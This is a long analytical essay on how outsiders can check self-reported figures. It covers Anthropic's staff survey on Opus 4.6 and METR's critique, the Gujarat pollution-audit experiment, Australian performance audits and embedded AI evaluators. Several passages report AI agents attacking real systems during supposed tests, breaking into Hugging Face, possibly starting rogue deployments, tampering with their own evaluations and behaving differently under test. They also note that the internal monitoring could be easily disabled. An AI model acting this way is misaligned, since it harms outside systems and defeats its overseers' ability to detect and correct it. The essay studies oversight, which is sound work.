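According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it does with its other leading models. Employees used it for research, model training and security, and it sometimes worked without a human operator. A model that sabotaged this work could do harm before anyone outside the company had heard of it. Unless Anthropic gives outsiders access, it has to assess that risk using its own monitoring and tests of versions that only it can run.

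### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 is useful here because METR later saw the questions, although the model is no longer Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools and scaffolding could, within three months, make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model instructions and lets it act. Earlier surveys focused on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one also included people in infrastructure and maintenance, although Anthropic acknowledged that people without much experience of a model may misjudge it.

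At first, 11 people said such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five, several of whom had given other answers inconsistent with their view, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 of 16.

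METR then reviewed the part of the Risk Report that relied on this survey. On 27 April 2026 it gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one covering the report as it stood and the other allowing for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix to the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, explains the corrections. One of the five people had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

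That may well be true, but it makes the reply a missing answer, not a "no". The Risk Report had nevertheless stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, which METR called inaccurate. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic had published the split in the first answers in the system card, but its readers could not have discovered the missing answer.

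A larger problem was that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff members had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

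METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, though it rated this a minor issue. Checking answers in one direction biases the count even if every conversation is honest. Suppose four of 16 people really think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question. Three of the four and three of the 12 then answer yes. If the company contacts only those six, it corrects the three mistaken yeses but never finds the mistaken no, so it counts three instead of four. African clinics whose managers queried only the low vaccination counts had the same problem in reverse. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

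The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. They read in its title and opening that the survey would help decide whether the model required "ASL-4", the next level of safeguards. The key question came under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought both could nudge staff towards understating what the model could do. But Anthropic had less to gain from a "no" than the title suggests. If the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic needed a certain level of security and a written case that the risks were acceptable. It already had the security, and had chosen to prepare a report on sabotage risks anyway.

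METR considered the small sample a minor issue as well. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had clearly said no, up to about 17 percent of staff could still have disagreed, since 0.83¹⁶ is about 5 percent. Asking 160 people would shrink that margin but would not remove an error that most of the staff share, just as more reports from one training agency cannot reveal the agency's bias. METR suspected there might be such an error because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

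Even a perfect survey would have answered only part of the question. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the data while people only chose the direction, AI could be advancing much faster even though the answer to Anthropic's question might still be no. The Risk Report also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming models would automate it first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

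### Why METR agreed anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's published evidence did not establish this. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It relied mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field.

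Unlike the survey, this evidence came from people independent of Anthropic. Its weakness is that ordinary users may not get the most out of a model. In Anthropic's test of speeding up low-level code, an experimental scaffold raised the best speedup from 190 to 427 times, more than an expert is expected to achieve in 40 hours. Still, with so many users, someone would probably have noticed a model that could replace researchers.

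Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by early February, and METR began its formal review on 6 March. Much of the evidence that METR found persuasive did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. In a separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR likewise wrote that several weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident.

When a company keeps a model internal, outsiders have no public use to observe. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is more capable than the models outsiders can try, so a reviewer would have less independent evidence about the system that most needs checking. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in its governance, can request an outside review of its risk reports, but the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

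### How much of the work AI does

AI developers also publish figures on how much of their own work AI now does. These are among the hardest to check, because they describe staff using internal tools on private code. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude had written a "large majority" of the code accepted into the company's production software. Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace.

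A claim about the share of code Claude writes is hard to interpret unless the company explains how it measured that share. The company can count lines of code or separate changes, and it has to decide who gets the credit when an engineer rewrites half of what a model drafted. If Claude produces 900 lines of routine tests and an engineer writes the 100 lines that took a week of thought, Claude has written 90 percent of the code by line count.

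The two claims are compatible. Suppose programming takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time, and AI cuts that part by 80 percent. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 + 8 = 68, so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast, even if AI writes nearly all the code. If programming takes less than half the time, even instant coding cannot double the pace. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how fast a company's research is progressing, which is what matters for the risk.

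The February survey had produced a higher estimate. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 increased their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent, or twice as much work in the same time. Six months later, with newer models, the company thought its research was not yet going twice as fast.

The two figures measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Someone who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for a colleague to check the results. People may also overestimate how much they gain, as METR suspected. The mean depends heavily on the largest answer. If all 16 people gave an estimate and only one said 700 percent, the mean of the rest was about 115 percent.

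Anthropic was less confident in its August judgement than before because its most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate. The share of code written by AI will also stop being informative as it approaches 100 percent, because it cannot keep rising as the models improve.

### What the published documents leave out

A long system card can still omit what a reader needs to check a result. The Opus 4.6 card gives the survey's results but not the form, so readers could not know that it had a single box for every probability from zero to just under 50 percent. The card's section on a week of outside biological testing with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, explains what the testers looked at but gives no findings, possibly for good security reasons.

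Security can also justify leaving out weaknesses. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in an unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. The public therefore knows gaps exist but cannot judge how serious they are.

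Unpublished evidence sometimes favours the developer. Anthropic privately gave METR further details of how staff used Opus 4.6, its scores on an index of AI capabilities and examples of its mistakes. METR found that these made the risk look lower, so Anthropic's published argument was weaker than the one it could have made. A reader who assumed the worst about all missing evidence, as the theory of unravelling recommends, would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

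Summaries can also lose uncertainty. In the system card, Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone", with an unclear margin to the threshold, and described its case that the model had not reached the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". In the Risk Report's summary, it called the model "far from" being able to fully automate the activities needed for research in key fields. In the report's main text, which METR quotes, it said the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. The system card and the summary can both be right, because full automation is harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, but someone who read only the summary would have come away with a much more confident picture.

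### The case for internal evaluation

The strongest reason to let developers test their own models is that they have the access and the skill. Anthropic could test Opus 4.6 throughout its training, remove its tendency to refuse and redesign the scaffold, the software around the model. An outsider using the standard scaffold would have got less than half the best result on the low-level code test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a critical review of the system card, objects that outside testers got only days with the model. A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous capability proves little, so a well-equipped insider may get much closer to the truth than a rushed outsider.

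Insiders can still miss problems despite their access. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment of the model's conduct had not caught, and suspected there was more. According to rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which are now fixed. Anthropic's own engineers had the same access for longer, but the METR employee's only job was to break the system.

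Developers also need accurate figures for their own decisions. A company that overestimates its model may give it work it will botch, and one that underestimates it may waste its researchers' time. A benefits office whose staff rely on a processing log every day has the same reason to keep its figures accurate. This incentive works best for errors that soon cause trouble. A researcher who trusts a model with too hard a task will find out within days. But if the company underestimates a small chance of catastrophe, it may see no sign of the mistake for years, and other people would bear much of the harm.

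Time pressure weakens the argument further. Anthropic admitted that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic recognised that a model with harmful aims could tamper with its own evaluation this way. It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of such aims, but that finding rested partly on the evaluations themselves. A model without harmful aims can also introduce errors that staff don't have time to catch.

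Employees may also be reluctant to give an unwelcome answer. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, said that Anthropic was "marking their own homework" and saw potential for groupthink and professional pressure in the survey. Five people did give a worrying answer at first, which is some evidence against this. But when their employer contacted them, all of those who gave a clear answer were more reassuring than before.

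Another argument is that developers publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic twice lowered scores for Opus 4.6 after launch, when it improved its method for detecting cheating. The changes were between 0.1 and 0.24 percentage points, and few people would have noticed if it had left the scores alone. The August report contained far more damaging material, including a higher rating for the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million conversations with contractors.

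This admission suggests that Anthropic is willing to publish at least some serious failures. It also shows that a serious failure can go unnoticed, and therefore undisclosed, for most of a year.

The evidence on how quickly Anthropic finds its failures is less reassuring. In 2026, some of its models attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office states that, by Anthropic's own account, the first incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a critic's reading, but the timing supports it. The transcripts had been available for months, but Anthropic began reviewing them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

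rud.is adds that the cyber incidents behind the higher risk rating all took place in a part of Anthropic's operations where monitoring sampled only 0.2 percent. If reviewers choose transcripts at random at that rate, they have a one in 500 chance of seeing any particular one. Even if 100 transcripts each contained an incident, the chance of seeing at least one would be only about 18 percent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). A company could honestly report that its monitoring had found no incidents when there had been dozens, so a count of incidents means little unless the company also publishes how much of the activity it checked.

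## What makes an outside check independent

Anthropic's monitoring could have missed dozens of incidents because it sampled so few transcripts. Outside checkers face the same limit when they sample a producer's records, and a bigger sample will not reveal errors that cannot be seen in the records. Checkers may also have reasons to overlook what they find, particularly if the producer hired them.

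### Three kinds of check

An outsider can review the producer's method, audit a sample of its records, or re-measure the outcome. Suppose a training agency reports that 600 of its 1,000 trainees found work. To review the method, the checker reads the agency's definition of "work" and its instructions to staff. This could reveal that the agency counts anyone who worked for a single day, but not that clerks ignore the instructions. To audit the records, the checker picks some of the 600 and asks for a payslip for each, which could expose invented jobs. To re-measure the outcome, the checker finds out independently which of the 1,000 have jobs, for example from tax records.

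| Error | Review of method | Audit of records | Re-measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition is misleading | Can catch it | Misses it | Can catch it, if the checker uses a better definition |
| Staff ignore the written method | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch the resulting error |
| Staff invent or alter entries | Misses it | Can catch it, if other documents contradict the entry | Can catch the resulting error |
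| Nobody recorded the outcome | Usually misses it | Misses it | Can catch it, if the checker does not rely on the producer's list of cases |

A sample of records, however large, cannot reveal a misleading definition or an outcome that nobody recorded. The spot checks in the Troubled Families Programme had the same limit.

Re-measurement catches the most problems, but it is usually the most expensive check and does not explain what went wrong. A checker who found that only 450 trainees had jobs would still need the agency's method and records to learn why it had reported 600.

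A sound method on paper is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. In 1999 GAO described useful ways for agencies to check their data, but did not assess how well the six agencies it visited had carried them out or whether their data had improved. GAO separately reviewed 24 agencies' plans for fiscal year 2000 and found that none gave full confidence that the figures would be credible.

### How many records to check

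If a share p of the entries are false, a random check of n entries finds at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5 percent are false, that probability is 64 percent for a check of 20 entries and 95 percent for a check of 60.

| Share of entries that are false | Check of 20 | Check of 60 | Check of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
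| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking 60 records works almost as well when there are a million in total as when there are a few thousand, so even a small outside body can usually detect widespread falsification.

Estimating the share of false entries takes far more records. If a check of 60 finds three false entries, the best estimate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent. The checker would need roughly 460 records to get within about 2 percentage points either way.

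The formula assumes that the checker draws at random from all the records and recognises every false entry. If the checker recognises only half of the false entries, a check of 60 records finds at least one 78 percent of the time instead of 95. If all the false entries come from one office in 20 and the checker visits a single office, the chance of finding any is 5 percent, however many records the checker reads there. If the producer picks the records, the formula does not apply.

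### Five conditions of independence

Whether a checker finds errors and reports them depends on the terms of the work as well as on skill. Five conditions matter most:

- Who chooses the checker. A producer with a free choice will tend to pick a lenient checker, so checkers who want more work have a reason to become known for leniency.
- Who pays. A producer that pays can threaten to stop, or can pay too little for the checker to do the work properly.
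- What the checker may see. A checker who sees only what the producer hands over cannot draw a random sample. AI companies, for example, set the terms of access for most outside evaluators of their unreleased models.
- Who controls publication. If the producer can hold back a bad report, the public will see mainly good ones.
- What follows from a bad finding. If nothing follows, the producer has little reason to improve. If the penalty is severe, the producer has more reason to put pressure on the checker, so the other four conditions matter more.

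### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choice and payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The scheme had strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and could pay as little as 10,000 to 15,000 ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

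Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took a provisional list of 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and divided it at random. They then removed ineligible plants from both groups by the same criteria, which left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

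- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

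The threat from a 20 percent chance of a backcheck grows with the number of visits an auditor falsifies. If each visit had an independent 20 percent chance, an auditor who falsified the results of ten visits would have had an 89 percent chance of a backcheck on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with independent readings from the same plants.

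#### What the auditors reported

The old system produced unreliable figures. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the backchecks, only 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the backcheck readings met the limit, and auditors falsely reported another 29 percent as meeting it.

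Some auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything. The backchecks found more very low dust readings than the auditors had reported, and an auditor who had measured such clean air would have had no reason to report a higher figure. Honest auditors could still have recorded lower readings than the backchecks at some plants, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters properly for the day, whereas the backchecks came unannounced. But plants would have struggled to get readings just below the limit so often.

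The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The share of dust readings just below the limit fell from 73 to 39 percent, but only 14 percent of the backcheck readings at those plants were in that range, so some false reporting continued even with randomly assigned auditors.

Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings from plants under the new system were 18 points less likely to show compliance. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

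#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Their comparison excluded plants that were also in a separate experiment with more frequent inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, though that estimate is less precise. The difference in air pollution was close to zero.

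This result is less secure than the one on reporting because it depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

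The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. More accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where a high reading had serious consequences.

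An independent auditor is also little use if a plant can avoid the audit, and the new system could not make plants submit one. Each year, roughly three in ten plants under either system submitted no audit, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them and others because they chose to risk a penalty.

#### Which part of the reform worked

The design cannot separate the effects of random assignment, flat pay from a central pool, backchecks and the accuracy bonus, because every plant under the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each alone. The new fee was also nearly double the average price under the old system, so the effect of independent payment cannot be separated from the effect of higher payment.

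The parts probably depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent their readings. They would still have a reason to please the plants that might hire them next if they were not randomly assigned. Even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of measuring.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports under the old system barely changed. But the researchers had also just assigned auditors to plants for the new year and shown the auditors their first-year accuracy scores, and either of those could have contributed to the rise.

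### Australia's audits of performance statements

The Gujarat auditors took new pollution measurements. Australia has tried a cheaper check on a much wider range of figures. Since 2015–16, Australian government bodies have published annual performance statements that compare their results with their targets. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits the federal government for parliament, reviews the method and audits the records behind some of these statements. It checks whether the measures are appropriate, whether the records support the results and whether the statement as a whole is fair.

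When ANAO reviewed ten bodies' statements from 2015–16 to 2017–18, only two had systems that could measure and report their performance reliably. In August 2019 the finance minister asked for a pilot, and ANAO began auditing three departments: Social Services, Veterans' Affairs and the Attorney-General's Department. In the pilot's second year, ANAO qualified its conclusions on 14.9 percent of their measures, meaning it warned readers about those measures. Recurring faults included measures that combined several targets without a stated number that the department had to meet, and case studies chosen without a clear method. Some measures also described a department's activity instead of what it had produced.

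The programme then expanded each year, according to ANAO's *Performance Statements of Major Australian Government Entities* (2026).

| Year | Bodies audited | Bodies with a qualified conclusion | Share of measures behind the qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 7% |
| 2022–23 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 4% |
| 2023–24 | 14 | 5 (36%) | 10% |
| 2024–25 | 21 | 6 (29%) | 4% |

In the latest round, the auditors qualified a conclusion either because a statement left out important information or because they could not get enough evidence to judge it.

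The falling percentage makes the latest improvement look larger than it was. All five bodies with a qualified conclusion in 2023–24 received another the next year, so the rate among the 14 bodies audited in both years did not fall. The overall rate fell because only one of the seven bodies added that year had a qualified conclusion. ANAO reports that the problems at the five bodies had generally become less extensive, which is consistent with the fall in the share of measures affected.

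The significant and moderate problems it found also fell, from 46 across 14 bodies to 30 across 21. But problems with the accuracy and reliability of results rose from 11 to 15, and ten of the 21 bodies had at least one. Departments seem to have improved faster at choosing measures and preparing statements than at proving their numbers.

Because the auditors also examined targets and definitions, they noticed problems that a check of the records alone would have missed. Veterans' Affairs had 12 measures of how quickly it processed claims, each with a target of processing only 50 percent on time. It raised these targets to 90 percent for 2025–26. The health department wanted preventable hospital admissions to fall in at least 27 regions in 2023–24 and 28 the following year. Admissions fell in 24 regions in the first year and only two in the second, but the department reported both results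 as "not met". Departments also used different labels for the same result. Achieving 80 percent against a target of 100 would be "substantially achieved" at the prime minister's department, "partially achieved" at Services Australia and "not met" at Home Affairs.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the audits caused. Nobody assigned the audits at random, and the bodies had several more years to get used to a new reporting system. The newcomers may have prepared well because they expected the auditors, or they may have been better run. ANAO also produces the findings and ratings that show its own programme succeeding. Parliament would learn more if someone else assessed the same statements before and after a first audit.

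The programme meets some of the five conditions better than others. The Auditor-General, who heads ANAO, serves a ten-year term. According to ANAO, nobody can direct which audits it conducts or how it conducts them. But it audits performance statements only when a minister asks. A parliamentary committee has recommended making these audits compulsory and letting the Auditor-General start them without the minister's approval.

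Publication could also be better. The finance minister presents the auditors' reports to parliament, but the bodies' own annual reports do not include them, so someone who reads only a department's annual report may never learn that the auditors found part of it unreliable. In 2025 the minister received the auditors' reports on 10 November and tabled them on 4 December. ANAO wants the auditors' reports and the annual reports published together, as already happens with financial statements.

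### Objections to outside checks

#### Cost

Outside checks can cost more than they are worth, especially for small programmes. In Gujarat, however, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and that the reduction in pollution was worth about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, because their estimate of the harm from pollution may not fit Gujarat and they counted only part of what plants spent on cleaning up. But the benefits could be much smaller than estimated and still exceed the costs.

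Checks can also become cheaper with practice. Total audit costs for the 14 Australian bodies audited in both of the last two years fell by 20 percent. ANAO's costs for auditing the Treasury fell from A$268,670 in 2022–23 to A$126,240 in 2024–25, even though the Treasury had added five measures. The Treasury figures exclude the department's own staff time. That time may be considerable, because some bodies said in the early years that they were preparing evidence especially for the auditors. ANAO replies that good everyday records should usually be enough.

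Cost still limits outside checks. The Australian National Audit Office will not expand its audits of performance statements in 2026–27 because of its budget. Random checks help because the producer does not know which records the checker will choose. The engineers in Gujarat rechecked only a fifth of the readings, but auditors had to consider every time that a reading might be rechecked.

#### Loss of context

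An outsider may misread figures that make sense to the people who produced them. Checkers can reduce this risk by showing the producer their findings before finishing the check. In 2024–25 the Australian auditors raised 85 findings partway through their work, and the audited bodies had resolved 52 of them by the end. These counts don't show how many findings came from the auditors' misunderstandings, but the bodies had a chance to explain or correct their figures before publication.

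Producers can also misunderstand their checkers. After the pilot, ANAO concluded that the bodies it audited did not know enough about its methods. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning a checker for more than a year when the producer's business takes a long time to learn, as with a company's accounts. A longer assignment would give the checker more context but also more time to become friendly with the producer, so someone other than the producer should still make the assignment and end it on a fixed date.

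#### Checkers who depend on the checked

Every checker depends on someone for money and access. The Gujarat results suggest changing that arrangement rather than giving up on outside checks, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plants no longer hired them. But the researchers followed the new system for only two years, and warned that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

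Public funding does not remove the problem either. The Australian National Audit Office lost an average of about A$5 million a year over the past five years, according to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2026), which reviews the office's budget for parliament. A government that dislikes an auditor's findings can weaken it by underfunding it.

ANAO asked to keep the fees it charges government-owned companies and similar bodies. These fees come to about A$15.9 million a year and currently go to the treasury. The committee sympathised but worried that ANAO might raise its charges or favour audits that earn fees over more important ones that do not. It preferred to increase ANAO's basic funding by A$10.5 million a year, which would not tie the auditor's income to the bodies it audits.

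#### Hostile checkers

A checker may want to find fault, as Sherman and Strang suspected of some evaluators of crime programmes. There is little sign of this in Gujarat, where the assigned auditors' readings still averaged about 0.09 standard deviations below the backchecks, so their remaining errors favoured the plants. The bonus may have helped, because it rewarded auditors for matching a second reading rather than for finding violations. In Australia, 15 of the 21 bodies received a clean conclusion in the latest round, although that alone does not prove the auditors treated the other six fairly.

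Someone can also check the checker. The Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee reports on Commonwealth performance reporting inquiry* (2023) describes an inquiry that covered ANAO's findings and how it conducted and scheduled its audits. A producer that considers a finding unfair should be able to publish a reply beside it, but not to block it. Rewarding the checker for accuracy is harder, because somebody has to repeat its measurement. Engineers can measure a chimney again two weeks later, but nobody can repeat an observation of a conversation between a clerk and a patient.

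## Outside evaluators at AI companies

The state required factories in Gujarat to submit audits, but an outside evaluator at an AI company is usually there only with the company's permission. The company decides who comes in, which models they test and which staff they question, and it often has a say in what they publish. Evaluators who push too hard may not be invited back. Even so, several developers let outsiders see much more in 2026 than they had before.

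### METR's changing terms

Outside testing of unreleased models goes back several years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, hacking and long autonomous tasks. But few organisations could do this work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, called the field "relatively nascent" and acknowledged that the lack of technical standards could make assessors' methods inconsistent.

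METR did its early reviews under non-disclosure agreements, some of which required the company's approval before publication. A company that can withhold approval can hide a bad result without outsiders knowing it exists, as in Dye's model of disclosure.

METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust.

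The companies had no right to approve METR's report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR then made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without public notice. It could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

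All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and left. The option to leave would matter more if the exercise became routine. If ten companies joined and the three with the worst results dropped out, a report on the other seven could be accurate about each and still make the industry look safer than it was.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful reviewer might drop such claims anyway, but if only the unflattering weak claims are dropped, the report will favour the company. Anthropic's staff survey had a similar fault, because the company followed up only the worrying answers. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stood by its conclusions.

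A serious accident in July 2026 put more strain on those relationships. Autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people to use. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their August report from less complete transcripts.

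OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that they had worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and that this worry had influenced their drafting and redactions. Investigators with a legal right to enter would have had much less reason to worry about this.

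The researchers also had more material than they could read, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. Access to a company's files is therefore not the same as evidence about what happened there. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

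In another review, between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. On this point the terms were worse than those of the Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so OpenAI was still the only source for the claim.

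### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, considers this inadequate. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious harm there. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where the model runs, and testing the model reveals little about those. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that final-version testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

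On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to non-public models, data or staff. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

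On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators are supposed to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, speak directly to staff and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled, and that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

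Accenture was an awkward choice because it is also Anthropic's business partner and earns money by helping firms adopt AI. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and a harsh report could damage a product that Accenture's own clients use.

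Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It justified this by the urgency of the work and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each one, but if they are all AI companies, it may still want a reputation for being easy to work with.

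Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, object that it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Although friendships and shared beliefs may remain, refusing payment takes away the company's most direct way to punish an unfavorable report.

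### Who controls publication

The companies and the evaluators were soon arguing about what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One Reuters source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

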